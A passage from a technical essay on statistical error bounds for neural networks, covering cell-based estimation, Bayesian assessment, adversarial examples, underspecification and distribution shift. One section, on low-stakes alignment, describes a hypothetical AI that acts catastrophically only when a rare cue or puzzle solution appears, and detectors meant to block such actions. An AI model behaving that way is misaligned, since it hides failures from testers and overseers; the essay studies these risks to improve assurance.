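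Suppose a function has one input between 0 and 1, with K = 2 and γ = 3. The recorded answers are accurate to within 0.01, the network is within 0.02 of each of them, and no input is more than 0.01 from a data point. The error is then at most 0.01 + 0.02 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.08. With a tolerance of 0.1, the network meets the condition for any input distribution, even with ε = 0. The data don't have to be a random sample, and 50 evenly spaced points are enough. But the same spacing requires 125,000 points for three inputs and more than 300 million for five.

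K has to come from knowledge of the problem, such as the physics of an aircraft. Data can show that a proposed K is too small, but not that it is large enough, because S could change sharply between two data points. For a classifier, the right answer jumps from one category to another, so a Lipschitz bound cannot hold across the boundary.

Levy and Perl object that verification is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They consider it unworkable beyond a few thousand neurons. It also requires access to the network's weights, which a supplier may want to keep secret. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases and doesn't imply a limit at any particular size. Still, these difficulties are real for large networks, though they matter less for small networks in aircraft systems.

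### Adding up small cells

The 2021 method of Zhao and colleagues deals with the jumps between categories by assuming a minimum distance between inputs that have different right answers. If the input space is divided into cells smaller than this distance, all the inputs in a cell should have the same right answer. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the minimum distance from labelled data, and divide the input space into smaller cells.
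2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell in use, by smoothing the distribution of collected inputs.
3. Draw random points in each cell and measure how often the network gets them wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability, and add up the results.

For example, if three cells have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and error rates of 0%, 1% and 20%, the overall error rate is 0.3 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.3%.

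The third step requires a right answer for each cell. If all the labelled data in a cell share one label, the method uses that label. If the labels differ, the method cautiously counts the whole cell as wrong. If the cell is empty, the network classifies random points in it, and the method treats the most common answer as right.

Zhao and colleagues' main example was a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points in a square into two categories. The closest points from different categories were 0.004013 apart, so the team divided the square into a 250 by 250 grid. They also tried two artificial datasets of the same kind and two image datasets.

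| Data | Cells examined | Error on the test set | Estimate from cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Artificial, sparse | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Artificial, dense | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 170,000 most probable | 2.35% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 most probable | 8.53% | 23.44% |

For the sparse data, the estimate is almost ten times lower than the test error. If the test points come from the input distribution, the test error estimates the same quantity directly, so the cell method is probably biased, although Zhao and colleagues say such differences arise because these networks are robust. The bias likely comes from how the method treats empty cells. If a network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the method takes its wrong answer as the correct one and finds no errors there. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which would explain why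 the gap is largest for that dataset.

The confidence limits also look too low. For the Siemens challenge, the published limit at 97.5% confidence is 0.4899%, barely above the unrounded estimate of 0.4891%. It appears to have been calculated by adding 1.96 times the listed variance to the estimate, but the formula uses the standard deviation, which would give a limit of about 0.88%.

Images are much harder because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dividing each of an MNIST image's 784 pixel values into 250 steps would create about 10¹⁸⁸⁰ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore used an autoencoder to compress each image into 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and divided the compressed space into cells instead. They examined only the most probable cells, and measured errors on slightly altered versions of images from each cell. Such alterations may rarely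 occur in use, which could explain why the CIFAR-10 estimate is so far above the test error. Neither the MNIST nor the CIFAR-10 estimate has a confidence limit.

Dong and colleagues revised the method to examine a random sample of neighbourhoods and calculate a weighted average with a confidence limit. They treated errors in the estimated probabilities as negligible, so the limit reflects only sampling uncertainty. They applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle and to a small ground vehicle that reads traffic signs. Training the underwater vehicle's network to resist harmful alterations lowered its estimated error rate. For the ground vehicle, the same kind of training reduced average precision, a standard score for object detection, from 0.98 to about 0.81, and may have made the network less reliable overall.

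One practical advantage of the cell method is that testers can estimate how often each cell occurs from unlabelled inputs. If the scanner moved to the second office, they could collect scans there and recalculate the overall error rate without labelling them, provided the answers and error rates for the cells were sound.

### Using what assessors already know

Unlike an ordinary test, Bayesian inference uses what assessors know about a network beforehand. It starts with a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible error rate, and updates it with the test results. It also produces the probability that the bound holds, which an ordinary test does not.

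The prior is hard to justify. Assessors may have good grounds for being 90% sure that the error rate is at most 0.1%, but not for choosing a complete distribution. Zhao and colleagues warn in their 2020 framework that filling in the rest of the distribution with a standard choice, such as a uniform distribution, can make the result too optimistic. They recommend conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the lowest probability given by any prior consistent with what the assessors can justify.

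Suppose the assessors are sure with probability a that the error rate is at most ε₀, and they want to show the weaker bound ε. A theorem in Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, gives the lowest probability that the bound holds after n inputs without an error:

a(1 − ε₀)ⁿ / (a(1 − ε₀)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − ε)ⁿ)

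The least favourable prior puts all its probability on two error rates. It puts probability a on exactly ε₀, because that is the error rate at which an acceptable network is least likely to pass the test. It puts the remaining probability on a rate just above ε, because that is where an unacceptable network is most likely to pass.

With a = 0.9, ε₀ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the assessors need 83 inputs without an error to be 95% sure of the bound. With a = 0.5, they need 326, which is more than the 299 inputs of an ordinary test at 95% confidence. The reduction in test inputs therefore comes entirely from the prior evidence. Testing doesn't help the assessors show ε₀ itself, because the lowest probability that the network meets it stays at a however many inputs the network gets right.

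It is not clear how assessors could justify a = 0.9 for a neural network. Zhao and colleagues divide the error rate into the unavoidable Bayes error, the extra error of the best network with the chosen architecture, and the extra error from training not finding that network. They hope that evidence from each stage of development, including proofs of robustness, can support claims about these parts. But a robustness proof puts almost no limit on the error rate, so assessors would have to use their judgement to get from the proof to a probability of 90%. Salako and Muhammad recommend using structured methods to collect expert opinions and repeating the calculation with other values of a that experts could defend.

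The theorem also assumes that errors on successive inputs are independent. Zhao and colleagues thought in 2020 that violating this assumption would make little difference when errors are rare, but called for more research. Salako and Muhammad calculated what happens if assessors have some doubt about independence. As the number of inputs without an error grows, the lowest probability first rises, then falls towards zero. This is because a very long run without errors may mean only that the network has met a stretch of easy conditions, and the least favourable prior gives this possibility as much weight as it can.

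### When records leave out the type of failure

Salako and Muhammad's main result concerns records that count failures without recording their type. They consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. If the monitor has never failed, it makes no difference whether the records distinguish these two types of failure.

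After a single failure, recording its type can greatly increase the number of failure-free decisions needed to restore confidence. In their example, the assessors start 90% sure that the monitor fails at most about once in 10 billion decisions. It then makes about 900 billion decisions without failing, which is enough for 95% confidence in a particular bound, and fails on the next one. If the records show only that it failed, about 10 billion more decisions without a failure restore the 95% confidence. If they also show the type of failure, the conservative method requires about 10 trillion.

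This can happen even though both calculations use the least favourable prior, because the more detailed record allows a prior that is even less favourable. Suppose the assessors think a good monitor might occasionally miss a danger but almost never intervene needlessly. A needless intervention is then strong evidence that the monitor is not good. If the record just says "failure", the assessors can explain it as a missed danger, which a good monitor might also produce. Conservative Bayesian inference gives the most cautious answer only for the records it uses, so leaving out a detail can make the result more optimistic.

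Salako and Muhammad suggest that assessors who don't know the types of the failures should repeat the calculation for every possible combination and take the lowest result. Two failures, for example, could be two needless interventions, two missed dangers, or one of each.

This remedy can be extremely strict. The figure of 10 trillion depends on each type of failure having a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. If the assessors can justify a minimum only for the two types combined, a good monitor might never fail in one of the two ways. A single failure of that type then reduces the lowest probability to zero, and further testing cannot raise it. So whether confidence can recover depends on a minimum far too small to measure.

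## What can still go wrong when the bound holds?

Suppose testers have shown that the bound holds, using correct labels and the kind of inputs the network receives in use. The bound still does not limit which inputs the network gets wrong or how much harm the errors do.

### Errors concentrated in one group

Let a group make up a share p of the inputs, and let g be the network's error rate within the group. The group's errors contribute p × g to the overall error rate, which is at most ε. Therefore:

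g ≤ ε/p

With ε = 0.01, the network can be wrong on up to 2% of a group that makes up half the inputs, 10% of a group that makes up a tenth, and all of a group that makes up 1%. The scanner network at the first office has an error rate of 4% overall, but 0% for ones, 7.5% for sevens and 10% for fours.

If a network makes any errors, the inputs it gets wrong form a group on which it is always wrong. Limiting the error rate in every possible group would therefore require a network that makes no errors, so developers have to name the groups they care about. If the network makes no errors on 299 randomly chosen members of a group, its error rate on that group is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. If the group makes up 1% of inputs, a tester who samples from all inputs needs about 30,000 samples to get that many members.

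Developers cannot do this for groups they don't know about. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, looked for such groups in three collections of X-rays. They report some results as detection rates and others as AUC, the chance that a network scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it.

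| Group | Share of images with the condition | Result for the group | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle hip fractures | 6% | 90.0% detected | 98.1% detected |
| Cervical hip fractures | 13% | 91.1% detected | 98.1% detected |
| Collapsed lungs with a chest drain | 80% | AUC 0.94 | AUC 0.87 |
| Collapsed lungs without a chest drain | 20% | AUC 0.77 | AUC 0.87 |
| Limb X-rays with degenerative joint disease | 43% | AUC 0.76 | AUC 0.91 |

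The hip network missed about 12 of 643 fractures, and about seven of these were among the 81 cervical ones. The lung result is more worrying. A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so the network did best on patients who were already receiving treatment and worst on those whose lives were still in danger. (The lung figures don't quite fit together, since the two groups would average about 0.91 if the comparison images were the same, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.)

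A radiologist found the hip groups by labeling every fracture in more detail, and found the chest drains by looking through the network's mistakes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic method, which clusters images by the network's internal features and compares the clusters' error rates. For collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 17% of images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster. For limbs, the clusters barely separated the groups.

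*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that clustering can fail because training encourages a network to ignore anything irrelevant to the label. The network's internal features may then no longer contain whatever sets the group apart. Hospital records may not help either, because they often omit details of how the image was taken. Some training methods, such as GroupDRO, reduce the error rate of the worst group instead of the average. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that these methods need group labels, or at least enough information to approximate the groups.

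### Errors over many uses

If errors are independent and the error rate is 1%, the chance of no error in 100 uses is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one error is about 63%. Reducing that chance to 5% requires an error rate of about 0.0005, and showing that the rate is this low at 95% confidence takes about 5,800 test inputs without an error. The scanner at the first office has a 4% error rate, so it would misread at least one digit on 48% of forms with 16 digits.

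When errors come in runs, fewer batches contain errors, but each affected batch contains more of them. In the extreme case, all 100 uses involve the same input, so there is a 1% chance that all 100 are wrong and a 99% chance that none are. The average is still one error per 100 uses. Whatever the pattern, the chance of at least one error in n uses is at most n × ε.

### Errors that cost more than others

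The condition treats a false alarm and a missed tumour as one error each. To take account of the difference, let c(i, o) be the cost of giving output o on input i, with a cost of zero for acceptable outputs. The requirement then becomes:

average of c(i, o) ≤ κ, where i is a random input from D and o is the network's output on i

Here κ (kappa) is the largest acceptable average cost. If every error costs 1, this is the original condition with κ = ε.

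Suppose missing a tumour does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. Network A misses a tumour on 0.5% of scans and makes no other errors. Network B raises a false alarm on 3% of scans and misses no tumours. Only A meets the condition for ε = 0.01, but its average harm per scan is 5 times that of a false alarm, compared with 0.03 times for B.

If no error causes more than C units of harm, the average harm per input is at most C × ε. If a test of n inputs finds no errors, the average harm is at most about 3C/n, at 95% confidence. With C = 1,000, showing that the average is at most 0.1 takes about 30,000 inputs without an error. When people cannot agree on how to compare the harm from different kinds of error, they can set a separate error bound for each kind, as Pai did for missed No Entry signs.

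### Errors close to almost every input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. The change is usually too small for people to notice. Inputs that the network gets wrong can be extremely rare and still be close to almost every valid input.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues explain how this is possible in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If random noise changes each number independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the straight-line distance between the noisy image and the original is typically 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54.

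Suppose the network is wrong whenever the image moves far enough in one direction. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in any single direction, so it moves the image more than 0.23 in that direction about 1% of the time. If the network is wrong on 1% of the noisy images, the errors must start about 0.23 from the original, which is about 24 times closer than a typical noisy image. Someone who knows the direction can change the image in that direction alone, while random noise spreads its changes over thousands of directions that make no difference.

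Real networks have more complicated boundaries between right and wrong answers, but for most of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images that Ford and colleagues tested, the nearest error they could find was at roughly the distance this calculation predicts. The 1% is an error rate on noisy images. D may not include such images, so a network with few errors on D can still have errors this close.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a similar result about the input distribution itself, for an artificial task. The network has to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point is on. If it is wrong on 1% of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about 2.33/√500, or 0.10, wherever the errors are. By comparison, the closest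 two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

One of their trained networks made no errors on 20 million random points, so by the no-failure rule its error rate is at most about 1.5 in 10 million, at 95% confidence. Yet a search that moved along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. In another experiment, they started training a simpler network from settings that made no errors. Further training reduced its average loss but introduced errors, because it minimised the average rather than the worst case.

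### Does geometry explain adversarial examples?

The theorem about spheres assumes that inputs are spread evenly in every direction, but images are not. Gilmer and colleagues showed that a set of errors could include 1% of MNIST digits and still be an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, much closer than its error rate alone required.

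*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated this effect for real image datasets and concluded that geometry was not the only cause. Prescott, Zhang and Evans improved the estimate in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021). They considered attacks that change each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, and estimated that geometry could still allow a classifier that makes some errors to withstand every such attack on more than 93% of images. The best network in a 2024 study withstood them on about 74%, so most of its failures need another explanation.

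Two papers from 2026 look for one. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) compared the same images at different resolutions. As resolution increased, each class of images occupied a rapidly shrinking share of the space of possible images, which violates the assumptions of most of the geometric theorems. Attacks still became easier. The paper leaves open whether this comes from the data or from the way networks are built.

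Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that adversarial examples exist because networks accept far too many inputs as members of each class. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network was at least 90% confident that it showed a given class, such as a cat. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas real photographs of a class varied in about 10 by the same measure. If the network's "cat" region fills almost the whole space, every picture of a dog is close to it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were harder to fool, as this explanation predicts. This correlation does not prove that large regions make networks easy to fool, but the finding fits well with the fact that the condition does not constrain behavior on invalid inputs,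 since training on photographs does little to make a network reject noise.

### Are adversarial examples valid?

If adversarial examples are invalid, a network that fails on them could still be right on every valid input. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, support this view with an artificial visual task whose right answers are known exactly. When they allowed only altered images that the task could produce, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared. The rest were mostly near the true boundary between classes and looked like ordinary difficult cases. In the task with two spheres, however, the search never left the spheres, so every error it found was on a valid input.

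For photographs, people have to judge whether an altered image is still valid. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the CIFAR-10 network that withstood attacks on 73.71% of images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to classify the other 2,629 images, which the network had misclassified either because of the attack or even without it. They judged 727 of these invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable. Removing them raised the network's score to 79.49%. The other 1,902 images were still recognisable, so most of the failures were real.

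In 39% of the 727 images counted as invalid, the attack had produced a clear picture of a different object, and most of the human judges agreed with the network on what it was. These images are valid, but their correct label has changed, as it did for the generated house numbers that no longer showed the original digit.

Whether an altered photograph is valid depends on the definition of V. Most altered photographs are valid if a person only has to recognise the object, but a density rule may reject them, and under the operational profile they are valid only if someone sends them. Mangal, Nori and Orso argue in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that a network which fails only on very unlikely inputs might reasonably count as robust. This is sensible when inputs arrive by chance, but it is a poor guide when an attacker is looking for errors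 and can send a one-in-a-billion input every time.

### Networks with the same score

Two networks that meet the same bound can still behave very differently. When each input has one right answer, they can disagree on at most a fraction 2ε of inputs drawn from D. But those disagreements may all fall in one small group of inputs. The bound also doesn't limit how much the networks disagree outside D.

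*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data but differ in other ways. The paper illustrates this with epidemic forecasts. Early case numbers show how fast infections are growing, which is the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. A growth rate of 0.1 per day could come from transmission and recovery rates of 0.2 and 0.1, or of 0.6 and 0.5, and both pairs fit the early data equally well. But in the standard model, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 1.5% with the second.

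To see whether this happens with neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of networks that differed only in the random choices made during training. They compared the networks on ordinary tests and on stress tests, which check a particular kind of behaviour.

| Networks | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers | 75.9% right, standard deviation 0.1 points | 19.7% right on heavily pixelated images, standard deviation 2.4 points |
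| 30 larger image classifiers | 86.2% right, standard deviation 0.1 points | 46.2% right on images with altered contrast, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| 100 versions of the language model BERT, working out what pronouns refer to | 96.0% to 96.5% right | Correlation of 0.26 to 0.51 between the model's gender associations and the share of women in each occupation |

Some of the BERT networks relied on gender stereotypes much less than others and were about as accurate, so accuracy did not depend on using the stereotypes. The ordinary scores gave little indication of which networks these were. Ten networks that classify skin conditions also varied more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03) on one skin type, which made up a fifth of the test images. Chance could explain the variation on the other skin types the study checked.

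*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) suggests caution about such differences. Networks trained with "lucky" random choices did better than others on one set of test images but no better than average on a second. The networks' error rates on the underlying distribution were almost the same, and most of the variation came from the limited size of the test set. This is a problem for choosing the best of many training runs by test score, but it does not refute underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues also found that chance could explain the differences on ordinary ImageNet images (p = 0.203), but it could not easily explain those on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings (p = 0.002).

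Later work has applied the idea mainly in medicine. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between training runs to the statistical test of whether one medical imaging model beats another, so a model needs a larger lead to justify the claim that it is better. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer, uses doctors' knowledge to restrict which models training can produce.

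### When an average is enough

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, have asked when good average behaviour is enough. In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions cannot matter much. Developers can then keep training the system on the decisions that arise, and correct its mistakes before they add up to a disaster.

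Christiano makes this precise by comparing the system with one that always acts as intended. Let B be the largest difference that one decision can make to the total value achieved, k the delay before the system can learn from a decision, and T the number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss to be at most proportional to:

B × k × √T

With B = k = 1, and ignoring constants, the total loss is about 100 after 10,000 decisions and 1,000 after a million, so the loss per decision falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind for simpler models but not for neural networks, although Christiano expects something similar to hold for them.

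This argument relies on continued training. A network with fixed parameters does not learn from its errors, but if it meets the probabilistic condition, its average loss per use is still at most B × ε. That is acceptable for film recommendations, where B is tiny. If one decision could destroy everything of value, B would be so large that neither bound would be useful. When any error is irreversible, the important quantity is the chance of ever making one. With an error rate of one in a million and a million independent uses a day, the chance of at least one error on the first day is 63%.

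Low stakes do not guarantee safety either. Christiano points out that things could go badly wrong through thousands of small changes if people do not understand what each one does. Monitoring the average helps only if people can tell good decisions from bad ones.

A network could also behave well except when it receives a rare cue. Suppose it does something disastrous whenever an image contains a certain mark, which appears in one image in 10 million. If it makes no other errors, it meets the condition for ε equal to one in a million. Passing a test of three million random images would establish this bound at 95% confidence, but there is a 74% chance that none of those images would contain the mark.

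### Can anyone demand more?

Trained networks would probably struggle to meet the stricter requirement of acceptable behaviour on every input, even if it applied only where an error would be catastrophic. Mangal and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that a trained network would be right on its entire input space. Progress on adversarial examples has been slow even for small photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated in 2024 that matching human performance with the methods of the time would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available.

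Some failures may also be impossible to find by testing. The notes *low vs high stakes alignment*, which discuss Christiano's work, describe a hypothetical AI that does something catastrophic only when its input contains the solution to a certain logic puzzle. A solution is easy to check but may be infeasible to find. Testers could then never produce the input that triggers the behaviour, even if they suspected it existed.

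One compromise is relaxed adversarial training. The tester only has to describe an input, such as "an input that contains a solution to this puzzle", rather than produce one. Training penalises the AI if it would behave badly on such an input. The tester doesn't have to solve the puzzle, but someone has to work out what the AI would do on an input that nobody has seen. According to the notes, even this weaker requirement may be too hard to meet.

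Another compromise is a fast detector that blocks catastrophic actions and is allowed a few false alarms. The hope is that an AI about to cause a catastrophe will act abnormally in a way the detector can recognise. If a network would cause a catastrophe once in 10,000 uses and the detector catches 99% of these, the rate falls to one in a million. If the detector also raises false alarms on 1% of ordinary uses, people would have to handle about one use in 100 some other way. But this calculation holds only if the detector catches 99% of this particular network's failures, and testers may have no examples of them.

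## Does the bound survive a change in the inputs?

A test shows the bound for one input distribution, D. Inputs often change afterwards, for example when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine or people in another country start using a product. The scanner network met the condition for ε = 0.05 at the first office but not at the second. How well a test result still applies depends on what has changed.

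### Three kinds of change

At the second office, people wrote the same eight images in different proportions. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) calls this a rate shift. Its example is a car whose network was trained on pictures taken by day and by night, but that then drives only at night.

Sometimes valid inputs arrive that had zero probability under D, such as a 1 with a long upstroke at an office where nobody used to write it that way. Park and colleagues call this a support shift. Statisticians call both cases covariate shift, because the inputs change but the right answer to each input does not.

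The specification can also change, which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls concept shift. Suppose the scanner moves to an office where everyone who draws the short-topped grid means a 1. The eight images occur as often as at the first office, but S now assigns 1 to that grid. The network already reads it as a 1, so its error rate falls from 4% to 1%. More often, a new specification raises a network's error rate, because training fitted the network to the old one.

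### Two limits on the new error rate

Let D′ be the new distribution, and let E be the set of inputs the network gets wrong. If N and S stay the same, so does E, and only its probability changes. The condition guarantees that E has probability at most ε under D.

The total variation distance between D and D′, written TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs. Since E is one such set, its probability can rise by at most TV:

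new error rate ≤ ε + TV

TV for a list of inputs is the sum of the increases in probability, ignoring the decreases. At the second office, the short-topped 7 rises from 3% to 20% and the closed 4 from 1% to 15%. If the other six images become rarer, TV is 0.17 + 0.14 = 0.31.

The other limit uses ratios. If no input becomes more than M times as likely, no set of inputs does either, so:

new error rate ≤ M × ε

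The closed 4 becomes 15 times as likely at the second office, so M is 15. The table compares the two limits for this move and two others.

| Change | ε | TV | M | ε + TV | M × ε | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner moves to the second office | 0.04 | 0.31 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Car drives only at night, after a test with half its pictures from the night | 0.001 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.501 | 0.002 | at most 0.002 |
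| A new way of writing 1 makes up 10% of digits | 0.04 | 0.10 | none | 0.14 | none | 0.036 or 0.136 |

The TV distance gives the exact answer for the scanner's move, because the only images that became more common are the two that the network misreads. It is nearly useless for the car. The distance does not shrink when ε does, so guaranteeing that an error rate of 0.001 stays within 0.002 would require a distance of at most 0.001. The ratio works much better for the car, provided that the night pictures look as they did in the test. It gives the earlier limit of ε/p for a group that makes up a share p of the inputs, with p = 0.5.

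Neither result helps with inputs that had probability zero under D. In the last row, the eight old images keep their relative frequencies and contribute 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 to the error rate. The new image, a 1, adds 0.1 if the network misclassifies it and nothing otherwise, and no test on D can show which. The bound from the distance covers the case where the network is wrong on every new image. The ratio has no finite value, because no multiple of zero equals 0.1.

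If the specification S changes for a share s of the new inputs, the error rate can exceed either limit by up to s.

For photographs, M and TV are usually unknown. Two samples of photographs almost never contain the same image, so comparing the samples directly would make any two distributions appear not to overlap. Developers can calculate M when they know that only the proportions of a few conditions, such as day and night, have changed. Otherwise they have to model the distributions or measure the error rate again.

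### How much accuracy do networks lose?

Even a careful attempt to reproduce a distribution can fail. In 2019, Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with new images from the original sources. For ImageNet, they used photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period. For CIFAR-10, two members of the team did the labelling that students had done for the original.

The best CIFAR-10 network misclassified 1.6% of the old test images and 4.5% of the 2,000 new ones. The 95% interval for its error rate on the old images ended at 1.9%, so a tester could have declared that it met the condition for ε = 0.02. On the new images, the 95% interval started at 3.6%. The best ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2% on 10,000 new images, a loss that Recht and colleagues equate with about five years of progress.

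The unchanged rankings suggest that tuning to the old images explains little of this fall. If so, the total variation distance between the two ImageNet distributions must be at least about 0.1, and it could be far larger. The step in which people judged whether candidate images were good enough seems to matter most. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest candidates, they recovered almost exactly the original accuracies.

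Larger changes also caused losses. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that methods designed to resist artificial changes, such as added noise, gave little or no consistent benefit on real ones. Training on more data helped, but even 1,000 times as much came far from closing the gap. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that even methods that excelled on artificial tasks still had large gaps on WILDS, a benchmark of ten real-world datasets that include satellite images and tissue slides.

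Newer models trained on huge collections of data often seem to handle changed inputs better. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that this success is often an "illusion", because the training data already included the supposedly unfamiliar kinds of input. A model trained on many sketches is still useful to someone who needs it for sketches, but its score on them is no evidence of how well it handles inputs that really are new.

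Detectors of AI-written text have a similar weakness. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), an ordinary language model with extra training matched or beat specialised detectors when the training and test texts came from the same benchmark. It did worse on other benchmarks, and training on several benchmarks together did not fully solve the problem. The share of AI texts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell much more than AUC, which averages over all false-alarm rates, so AUC understates the decline for someone who wants few false accusations.

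In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied changes in what people ask chatbots. They sorted real prompts by date, type of user and location, and trained 81 models on 27 of the resulting collections. They tested the models on prompts from later months, other users or other places, in 192 combinations. For each combination, GPT-4o compared the model's answers with those of another model trained on prompts like the new ones.

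The models lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the new prompts came from a different type of user. Two equally good models would each lose at most half. Matching the training prompts to the users clearly helped, but the 73% doesn't measure a fall in accuracy, since a losing answer may still have been acceptable. The rival model may also have had an easy advantage if a few heavy users kept sending similar prompts.

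### Does accuracy before a change predict accuracy after it?

On Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet images, a network's accuracy was close to 1.11 times its accuracy on the old images, minus 20.2 percentage points. For a network that was right on 78.0% of the old images, this formula gives 66.4%, and the measured accuracy was 66.1%. Researchers have found similar linear relationships for many other changes in the inputs and call the pattern "accuracy on the line". It suggests that developers can choose the network with the best score on the original test and expect it to remain the best when the inputs change.

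The line alone does not transfer an error bound. Estimating its slope and intercept requires labelled inputs of the new kind, and a developer who has those can test the network on them directly.

The pattern can also hide groups of images for which the opposite is true. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 networks for each of several tasks. A program then searched the images from the new setting for a subset on which networks with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. To check that the result did not depend on the particular networks used in the search, they measured the correlation again on other networks.

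For chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation between old and new accuracy was 0.86 over all the images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images (77% of the total). The rise in overall accuracy must therefore have come from the remaining 23%. For wildlife photographs from a new camera location, the correlation was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on about 16% of the images. That subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared scenes, while the other photographs included bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight.

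Salaudeen and colleagues think the better networks relied more on shortcuts, such as daylight, that work in the training data but not elsewhere. Difficulty alone does not explain the result, because the correlation was close to zero instead of negative on the images that the networks got wrong most often. However, the size of the subset varied widely, and it was only 6% of the images in a task where networks trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons had to recognise sketches.

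Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most benchmarks show accuracy on the line because they contain no change that makes shortcuts harmful. They recommend building tests around natural upheavals such as a pandemic. If they are right, the pattern reflects the kinds of change that researchers happened to collect, and a developer facing another kind cannot rely on it.

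### A validator as a guard

Dola and colleagues end their paper by proposing that inputs to deployed networks be checked before the network runs, as ordinary programs check theirs. A validator estimates how closely each input resembles the training data. If the validator accepts the input, the network computes an output. Otherwise the program returns an error.

The guard changes what the condition covers. Let A be the set of inputs that it accepts. The claim becomes:

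Pr(o ∈ S(i) | i ∈ A) ≥ 1 − ε

Here i is any input that arrives, and o is the network's output. The accepted inputs have replaced V, so the claim no longer covers valid inputs that the guard rejects. It does cover invalid inputs that the guard accepts, and any output for those is an error.

The second group can matter a great deal. Suppose one image in five is invalid and the guard is as accurate as Dola and colleagues' validator for house numbers, which rejected 2.4% of valid images and accepted 6.19% of invalid ones. Of 10,000 images, the guard would accept 7,808 valid and 124 invalid ones. The invalid ones alone give an error rate of 1.6%, so the system would fail the condition for ε = 0.01 even if the network read every house number correctly. With the accuracy of their validator for handwritten digits, the invalid images would contribute an error rate of 0.35%. Both calculations assume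 that the invalid images the system receives in use resemble those in the calibration data.

Developers now have to report two numbers, the error rate on accepted inputs and the share of inputs accepted. A guard that rejects everything never lets a wrong answer through. Suppose the scanner's guard applies the earlier 5% cut-off on training density, which removes the slanted 4 and both images that the network misreads:

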